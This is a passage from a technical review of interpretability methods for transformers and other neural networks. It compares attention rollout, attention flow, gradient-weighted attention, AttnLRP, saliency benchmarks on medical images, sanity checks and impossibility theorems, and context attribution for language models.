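The scores also depend on the identity matrix, without which the two patches would get 0.84 and 0.16. Rollout gives the residual connection a weight of exactly half in every layer and at every position, but the true share of information it carries depends on the norm of the attention output relative to that of the vector it is added to.

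Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small, six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, which usually depends on one word. They then compared the maps with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. For the last layer, the rank correlation rose from 0.29 with plain attention to 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, where they compared the maps with gradients instead, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

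Rollout combines attention across layers, but the result is still an attention map by the definition used here. It leaves out the value vectors and the layers between the attention steps, and it does not separate positive from negative contributions. It also does not depend on the output, so it gives the same map for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the result as propagation through attention rather than as what happens to the hidden states.

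Rollout is even less suited to models that generate text, because each position can attend only to earlier ones, which biases the result towards the start of the input. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that also accepts images, large artifacts appeared at the last two image patches. In a test of locating objects in photographs, rollout's average precision was 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect on the output.

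### Attention flow and Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it calculates the maximum flow from the class token at the top to that token at the bottom, given that a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

In the two-patch example, 0.1 can reach patch 1 directly and another 0.4 through position 2, for a total of 0.5. Patch 2 can receive 0.4, and the class token's own input can receive 0.5. The three flows add up to 1.4, which is more than 1 because the method calculates each flow separately and two of them can use the same connection. Each flow is therefore an upper limit on how much could have reached that input and doesn't measure the share that actually did.

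Attention flow agreed with gradients slightly better than rollout did on the verb task (0.61 against 0.54 in the last layer). But Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the ratio is more than 400,000, which explains why later comparisons usually leave attention flow out.

Attention flow has a theoretical argument in its favour. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, while attention weights and leave-one-out scores are not, except in a degenerate case. They recommended using attention flow alongside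 more traditional explanations where practical, because Shapley values have many desirable properties.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because a Shapley value is only as relevant as the payoff it divides. Sarpong and Commey write that the payoff function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods. Attention flow uses only attention weights, so its payoff is an amount of flow, not the model's prediction. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' maximum flows, so each member's Shapley value is its own flow. The paper calls this correspondence trivial. It also suggests that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's construction may break one of the Shapley rules, since two equal players could receive unequal amounts.

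### Weighting attention by the class

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) kept the multiplication across layers but changed what goes into it. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a class and pass relevance backwards from its score through the whole network, with rules derived from LRP.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
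3. In each head, multiply the gradient by the relevance of the attention weight, and set negative products to zero.
4. Average over the heads, add the identity matrix, and multiply the layers together as in rollout.

For layer $l$ with $H$ heads, the matrix that replaces the one in rollout is

$$\bar A_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_{l,h}\odot R_{l,h}\big)^{+}$$

where $\nabla A_{l,h}$ is the gradient, $R_{l,h}$ is the relevance, and the plus sign means that negative entries become zero.

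In the first step, Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance at residual connections and matrix multiplications. A residual connection adds two vectors, and if these are large with opposite signs, the unscaled relevance of each can become enormous even though the total stays the same. Multiplying two matrices, as attention does, can change the total.

The gradient adds information that rollout lacks. In the one-layer text classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to a word's attention weight is the word's projected value, which depends on the value vector and the chosen class and can be negative. Including the gradient makes the result a saliency map, because the scores now relate to a chosen output and attention is only one of the quantities used to compute them.

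Chefer and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs to test the maps on a vision transformer. They masked increasing shares of the pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and averaged the network's accuracy over these steps. They also measured how much the maps overlapped with object outlines in 4,276 photographs.

| Map | Accuracy, highest-ranked masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, lowest-ranked masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
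|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| LRP, standard rules | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Plain attention beat both older saliency methods, neither of which was designed for transformers. Applying the new weighting to the last layer alone beat rollout on two of the three measures, so most of the gain came from the gradient and relevance rather than from combining layers.

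Rollout did well partly because a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right region when a photograph shows only one object. Chefer and colleagues' clearest evidence for class weighting therefore comes from pictures with two objects of different classes. Their method highlighted the object whose class was chosen. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the class, though not convincingly, and the other methods gave nearly the same map for both classes. One of these was LRP, which starts from a chosen class, so using the class in the calculation does not guarantee visibly different maps.

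### A problem with multiplying twice, and AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) object that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives something close to the square of the relevance. In the one-layer classifier example, "dull" had a weight of 0.1 and a projected value of −4, so its gradient and relevance are both negative and their product is positive. Chefer and colleagues' formula would therefore count "dull" as the strongest evidence for a positive verdict.

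Multiplying the attention weight by its gradient, without the relevance, avoids this error. Achtibat and colleagues report that Chefer and colleagues made this change in a later paper because it made the maps more faithful in cross-attention layers. The change is also consistent with the removal tests by Liu and colleagues, in which the simpler product indicated the wrong direction of effect less often than the version with relevance. Both versions still discard negative products, so neither can show evidence against the class.

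AttnLRP gives up the multiplication of attention maps altogether. It passes relevance backwards from the chosen output to the input, with a rule for each kind of operation:

- A step that transforms each number separately, such as a ReLU, passes its relevance on unchanged.
- A matrix product, such as attention weights times values, gives half of the relevance to each factor.
- The softmax sends relevance $R_i$ back to the raw attention scores $z_i$ according to $z_i\,(R_i - \alpha_i\sum_j R_j)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight.

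The first rule matters because earlier versions of LRP for transformers often did not fully apply it. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), they did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately between attention steps.

The softmax rule lets relevance pass through the keys, a path that Ali and colleagues had blocked, but the softmax then absorbs some of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input.

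The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the three-word review, whose score was 0.2. The results are on different scales, so only their signs and order are comparable.

| Word | Attention weight | Relevance times gradient | Attention times gradient, negatives dropped | AttnLRP | Effect of removing the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| dull | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.47 |
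| charming | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.77 |

AttnLRP gives all three words the right sign, and it is the only one of these methods whose scores reflect that "the" dilutes the other words. However, like gradient times input, it gives different results when the same amount is added to every raw score, even though the prediction stays the same. Subtracting 1 from every raw score, for example, would shrink AttnLRP's score for "dull" by about half.

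In AttnLRP, attention is one of the operations that relevance passes through, and no attention map appears at any stage. It is purely a saliency method and takes about as much compute as one backward pass. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues add a further rule for linear layers to suppress noise, a rule they did not need for language models.

### Patches that collect attention

These methods do not remove a defect in the attention weights themselves. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) recounts that Darcet and colleagues (2023) found artifacts in the attention maps of vision transformers trained with and without labels. A few patches, often in plain background, develop hidden states with an unusually large norm and receive much of the attention, similar to attention sinks in language models. The map then has bright spots on areas that contain only background, such as sky or wall.

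To fix this, they trained the network with a few register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. The network can use these instead of background patches, and the artifacts disappear. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar effect without retraining. They traced the large norms to a small set of neurons and shifted those neurons' activity to an extra token.

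A cleaner attention map is easier to read but not necessarily more complete. If a register gathers information about the whole image and the class token attends to it, some of the evidence reaches the class token through a token that corresponds to no image patch, so the map doesn't show where that evidence came from.

Registers have not solved the problem of using attention maps to find objects either. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) still describes the class token's map as noisy, and its method searches all the heads of self-supervised networks for information about objects.

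### Filtering the heads

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that attention is a good explanation once the noise is removed. Their method, RFEM, runs rollout separately for each head and keeps only the values in each resulting map that exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations. It then adds up the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class.

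Running rollout separately for each head number is hard to justify. For "head 3", it multiplies the attention matrices of the third head in every layer, but these heads have no special connection to each other, because each layer combines the output of all its heads before passing it on. The numbering is arbitrary, and a different numbering would give different maps.

The results were nevertheless good. Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with where people looked in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings and where people pointed a mouse in 1,000 everyday scenes. They also removed pixels in order of importance and measured the average confidence that remained.

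| Map | Correlation with gaze, buildings | Correlation with pointing, scenes | Confidence after removal, buildings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.345 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.676 | 0.282 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.630 | 0.414 |

The first two columns measure only plausibility, because a network may classify a building by details that visitors ignore. In the third column, which bears on faithfulness, filtering alone helped a little and the gradient helped more. The best "attention" result in the table therefore comes from a map that combines attention with gradients.

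On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Ayyar and colleagues used a stricter removal test, which compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. AttnLRP scored highest at 8.69, followed by RFEM-Class at 8.33 and RFEM at 8.05. RFEM came close even without any information about the class, but most ImageNet photographs show a single, central object, which again makes this easier.

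Speed is a clearer advantage. RFEM took 0.012 seconds per image and rollout took 0.011, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP and 0.18 for Chefer and colleagues' method. Achtibat and colleagues criticize rollout-based maps for their checkerboard patterns, but Ayyar and colleagues found such a pattern in AttnLRP's maps too.

### A controlled comparison across networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026). They applied 13 methods to eight trained networks: one convolutional network, one standard vision transformer and six newer designs. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same processing throughout. The table gives some results for the standard vision transformer. RISE, like LIME, masks random parts of the image.

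| Method | Brightest point inside the object's box | Change in the map after a small change to the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.65 | 2.69 |

Rollout was the most stable method but almost useless for locating the object, given that a random point scores about 0.61 for falling inside the box. The two results are connected because rollout's maps were nearly flat, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Nishankar and colleagues recommend rollout only where stability matters more than precision.

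Grad-CAM's strong result seems to contradict Chefer and colleagues, who found it worse than plain attention. However, they applied it to the class token's attention in the last layer, while Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the hidden states of the patches. The box is also a looser target than the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues found that 56 percent of Grad-CAM's map fell inside that outline, compared with 18 percent for a random map. They did not calculate this for rollout or AttnLRP.

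The benchmark provides little evidence about which maps are faithful. Its first measure, the correlation between scores and the effect of altering pixels, did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). On the second measure, rollout had the lowest score of the 13 methods on the vision transformer, but the differences between methods across networks were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Nishankar and colleagues also removed the signs from all maps before scoring them, which discards one of AttnLRP's main advantages over attention.

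Rankings carried over poorly from one network to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the box for 98 percent of images with the convolutional network but only 55 percent, below the random level, with one of the newer transformers.

Rollout and AttnLRP could not be included in most of these comparisons. Rollout needs a class token that attends to every patch, and none of the six newer designs has one. Some restrict attention to small windows, and others replace the softmax. AttnLRP's published software has no rules for these kinds of attention, so Nishankar and colleagues reported it only for the standard vision transformer. Gradients and masking worked on all eight networks.

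## Medical image classifiers and the failures of saliency maps

Bastings and Filippova advised researchers to use saliency methods instead of attention maps. Medical imaging is a hard test of that advice because doctors may act on a map and experts can outline the disease it should highlight. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model relies on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots.

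### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well saliency heatmaps locate disease. They trained convolutional networks to detect ten findings in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Each prediction came from an ensemble of 30 networks. The team then applied seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion.

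Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings separately, which showed how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping everything above a brightness threshold, then measured its overlap with the reference outline as for the DINO maps, but on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the hit rate, the share of X-rays in which the map's brightest point falls inside the reference outline.

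Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best, so the study compared this pair with the radiologists. Its overlap was on average 24.0 percent lower than theirs in the published version (26.6 percent in a preprint from July 2022), and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2 percent lower. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, its overlap was 56.1 percent higher than the radiologists'. That probably means the radiologists disagreed with one another about where the consolidation ended.

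### Whether the map or the model is at fault

These scores cover only X-rays in which the network correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap. But Saporta and colleagues write that it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method causes a poor overlap.

The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to one without it.) Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time, and the map's overlap with the device was 0.163. The map may be wrong, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid that can't follow a thin tube. Or the network may recognize these X-rays by something else, such as the patient's position, in which case a faithful map should miss the device. A short stretch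 of tube may also be enough for the network to detect the device, in which case the low overlap isn't an error in either the map or the model.

One way to investigate is to cover the region the radiologists outlined and the highlighted region in turn, and measure how much the score changes each time. Another is to build a network whose map is part of the prediction, so that if the map highlights the wrong place, the error is more likely to be in the model than in the map. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that explains its predictions patch by patch. On the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues studied, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

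High overlap between saliency maps and experts' outlines calls for the same caution. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps of 912 images and radiologists' outlines of the tumours. When three radiologists saw the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and they read the images about 25 percent faster. But they read each image without the map first, so seeing it a second time could account for much of the improvement. The paper also calls its Grad-CAM maps "attention maps", a confusion of names that began with the early captioning work.

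### Attention maps and experts' boxes

Saporta and colleagues tested no attention maps. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared the class token's last-layer attention with Grad-CAM and with Chefer and colleagues' method, using images of bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflamed oesophaguses and bone abnormalities. On each dataset, the researchers trained four vision transformers with different starting weights, and medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images.

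The brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box in an average of 69 percent of images across the 16 networks, compared with 64 percent for Chefer and colleagues' method and 47 percent for Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues' method had the highest overlap at 0.39, followed by attention at 0.36 and Grad-CAM at 0.27. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the single most important location and Chefer and colleagues' method for everything else.

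A more accurate network did not necessarily have a more plausible attention map. One network, trained from scratch on polyps, classified 96.0 percent of images correctly, and the brightest point of its map was inside the box 96 percent of the time. Another, first trained to classify ordinary photographs, got 99.7 percent right, but the brightest point of its map was inside the box only 36 percent of the time. On the breast scans, the average overlap was no higher than 0.08 for any method on any network. The boxes are also a crude standard, because those for bones and oesophaguses were often so large that an imprecise map could score well.

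Attention maps are also common in digital pathology, where classifiers split a very large slide into patches and often combine them with an attention layer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations, says these maps highlight the patches that drive a decision. But *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that patches with little attention can still contribute substantially, because the network also has nonlinear steps.

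### Removal tests on breast MRI

Comparing maps with experts' boxes measures plausibility. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) instead used removal tests to measure the faithfulness of seven kinds of map for a breast MRI classifier. One vision transformer processes each slice of a three-dimensional scan, and a second transformer combines the slices and predicts "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The classifier labeled only 57 percent of the 116 test scans correctly, although it was better at recognizing malignant cases (an AUROC of 0.81).

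Two of the methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use attention alone. Poolpol and colleagues multiplied these maps by the second transformer's attention to each slice. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average gradient.

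The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5 percent, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the model's confidence over all the steps. A faithful map should produce a low average. The insertion test started with an empty image and restored the highest-ranked patches first, so a high average is better.

They also tried four ways of removing a patch: filling it with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the darkest value in the scan, and excluding it from the transformer's attention computation (attention masking). The first two values lie outside the range of the test scans. The table gives deletion scores for maps of a chosen class (lower is better).

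| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the choice of map hardly mattered, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order. All the black-patch scores were close to one third, about what guessing among three classes would give, probably because the patches ruined the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, the maps differed much more clearly from a random order, so Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of the study.

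They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. Their figures support the weaker claim that the removal method mainly determined whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places in every column, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Their order also depended on the measure, with gradient attention rollout slightly ahead over the first 30 percent of deletions and Grad-CAM slightly ahead on insertion.

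The comparison between attention and gradients depended on another choice. Unlike an attention map, a gradient map can use the class that the test measures. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient map over the three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients. These are the results with attention masking:

| Map | Deletion, chosen class | Deletion, no chosen class | Insertion, chosen class | Insertion, no chosen class |
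|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |

(GMAR is missing from both tables because the paper gives two different deletion scores for it under the same conditions, 0.412 and 0.445.)

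Without a chosen class, the gradient maps were no better than attention overall. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the gradient methods' usual advantage comes from information about the class. But Grad-CAM did so much worse than attention that the averaging may have damaged it in other ways. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" can also use the class information, and with it Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were clearly better than attention. Grad-SAM also used the class but was not clearly better than attention.

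How the maps looked was a poor guide to their scores. For a malignant case, all the maps of the chosen class highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse map but had one of the two best deletion scores.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on blood cell and breast ultrasound images, using four kinds of transformer. They report that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but on both datasets its deletion scores were better than rollout's with two of the transformers and worse with the other two.

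They also use heatmaps to explain mistakes. When a network classified a benign lesion as malignant, the map highlighted the lesion, and they suggest that the network relied on features such as irregular margins. This is a guess, since the map shows only which part of the image influenced the classification.

### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of a more basic question, whether a map depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculates the maps. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. In the paper's medical example, if a map stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it does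 not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

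Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers had randomized many layers. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the original picture shows through whatever the gradients are. The maps still looked alike when the signs of the scores were removed, but the signs themselves changed, and with them included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

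### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model, but think that some failures come from the choice of images. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Its map then looks like the trained network's, although the saliency method may be sound.

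Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a network with random weights, so it passed the revised test. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients passed it too.

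Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that random noise easily passes the test. Maps score well on it if they differ before and after randomization, and two maps of random noise are bound to differ. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success on the test. When Binder and colleagues evaluated the methods by covering parts of images instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

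Their second objection is that a partly randomized network still shares much with the original. Suppose the lower layers compute $\phi(x)$ and the upper layers turn this into the output $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake in the background, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after someone randomizes $g$. This is a good reason not to demand a completely new map, but only while the lower layers are intact. It does not explain why the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the whole network.

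*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that its maps change much more when the model's weights are randomized. This fixes one known fault, but a noisy method could also pass the checks, so passing them is not enough to validate a method.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's output. The theorem concerns questions about small changes to an input, such as whether the predicted risk would rise if a measurement were slightly higher, or whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

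The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the question is about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with many different straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

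Two models with one input each illustrate the problem. For both, the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also reaches 1 at $x=1$. Because of completeness, the score must be $f(1)-f(0)=1$ for both models. But increasing the input to 1.1 raises model A's output to 1.1 and lowers model B's to 0.9, so the score doesn't show whether a larger input will raise or lower the output.

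Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is possible for any two local behaviours and any number of inputs. Suppose that someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has a certain effect. Across all the models that person considers possible, the guaranteed rates of correct answers satisfy

$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves a total of 1. Under the theorem, the scores cannot guarantee anything better than guessing unless the user knows more about the model. The rates are worst cases, so the scores may not mislead on every model.

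Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested changes to single pixels, while doctors usually read a heatmap by region.

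*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler models with correlated inputs. It also has a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs instead of single ones.

### Narrower questions and repeated queries

Several uses of saliency scores remain valid despite the theorem. The common methods describe linear models correctly. Where the gradient exists, it always correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, as it does for models A and B (slopes of 1 and −1). Integrated gradients still divides up the difference between a prediction and its baseline, as intended, but it is a mistake to use that division to predict what a small change would do. Elisha and colleagues similarly want researchers to judge a map by the question its user is asking.

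For a sufficiently precise question, a map may be unnecessary. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, one can alter the watermark many times and run the model on each version. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes, provided that there is a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. For one pixel that may change by up to $\delta$, and an effect on the output of at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of detecting the effect in $n$ random tries is

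$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With $L=1$, a 5 percent change in the pixel and a 1 percent effect on the output, each try succeeds with a probability of 0.4, so five tries find the effect 92 percent of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, which may matter only in combination, the number rises to roughly 20,000. That is a lot for one X-ray, but the answer comes with a guarantee that no heatmap offers. If people only want to know what happens without the watermark, one run on an edited image is enough, subject to the usual doubts about unfamiliar inputs.

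### Whether these failures favour attention maps

Attention maps do no better on the general tests. The first step of Adebayo and colleagues' experiment randomizes only the output layer. This would not change a vision transformer's attention map, because the network computes its attention weights before the output layer. Randomizing the attention layers would change the map, just as the built-in maps of a specially designed transformer changed in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Such a change shows that the map depends on those layers, but not that it explains the output.

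The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover attention weights, which sum to 1 rather than to a difference in output. But as in the one-layer text classifier, these weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a change would raise or lower the score.

These failures are evidence against relying on either attention maps or saliency maps, but only saliency methods offer a partial remedy. A user can choose which output to explain and what to compare it with, keep the sign of each score, and use gradients to study small changes to the image or remove parts of it to study large ones. In a clinic, it seems safest to treat either map as a suggestion about which region of the image to alter before running the model again.

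## Tracing a language model's answer to passages in its prompt

Altering the input and running the model again is practical when a doctor has one suspicious region in one image. It takes a lot of computation when a language model answers a question from documents thousands of words long and a user wants to know which passages led to a particular sentence of the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of finding those passages context attribution.

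Context attribution looks for the passages that caused the model to write a statement, whereas a citation should point to a passage that supports it. If the model misreads a passage and writes something false as a result, that passage caused the statement but does not support it.

### Measuring influence by removing passages

Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the documents into sources, usually sentences. They set $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays in the prompt and $v_i = 0$ if they remove it, and then calculate

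$$f(\mathbf{v}) = p(\text{statement} \mid \text{sources with } v_i = 1,\ \text{question},\ \text{answer so far})$$

A source in the prompt influences a statement if removing the source makes the statement less probable. One forward pass gives this probability, because the model scores its original statement instead of writing a new answer. As with other methods that delete parts of a text, the probability may fall because the text with the gap is unusual input for the model, even if the source had little influence.

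Leave-one-out needs a separate pass for every source, so an article of 98 sentences takes 98 passes, plus one for the complete text. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that if the output responds smoothly enough to partly removing tokens, the number of evaluations needed to estimate every token's effect depends on the accuracy required, not the prompt's length. Each evaluation also computes derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary pass.

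Leave-one-out also misses repeated evidence: if two passages state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, both get a score of zero. ContextCite removes about half of the sources at a time instead:

1. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on this subset and convert the statement's probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
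3. After 32 or more runs, fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sources were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

Both copies of the fact are now missing from a quarter of the subsets. If the converted probability is 4 with at least one copy and −2 with neither, it averages 4 across subsets with the first copy and 1 across subsets without it. With enough runs, each copy therefore gets a score of about 3.

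ContextCite is close to LIME, with passages in place of words. It fits its linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so 32 runs were enough for one 98-sentence article in which only two sentences mattered much to the response. Relying on so few runs can fail when more sources matter. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each fit. In one test, ContextCite identified 41.6 percent of the true sources, while a method based on attention weights identified 56.0 percent.

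Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, gradients, semantic similarity and attention, using two models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods. The attention score for a source was the total attention weight on it, averaged over all heads and layers. This score did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a user would need to test it on a new model before relying on it.

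### Learning how much each head counts

ContextCite has to repeat its runs for every new answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) designed AT2 to do the compute-intensive runs once, then use attention weights alone to predict the effects of removing passages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that averaging attention across heads fails because heads have different functions. Idle heads, which attend mostly to attention sinks, probably distort the average too. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

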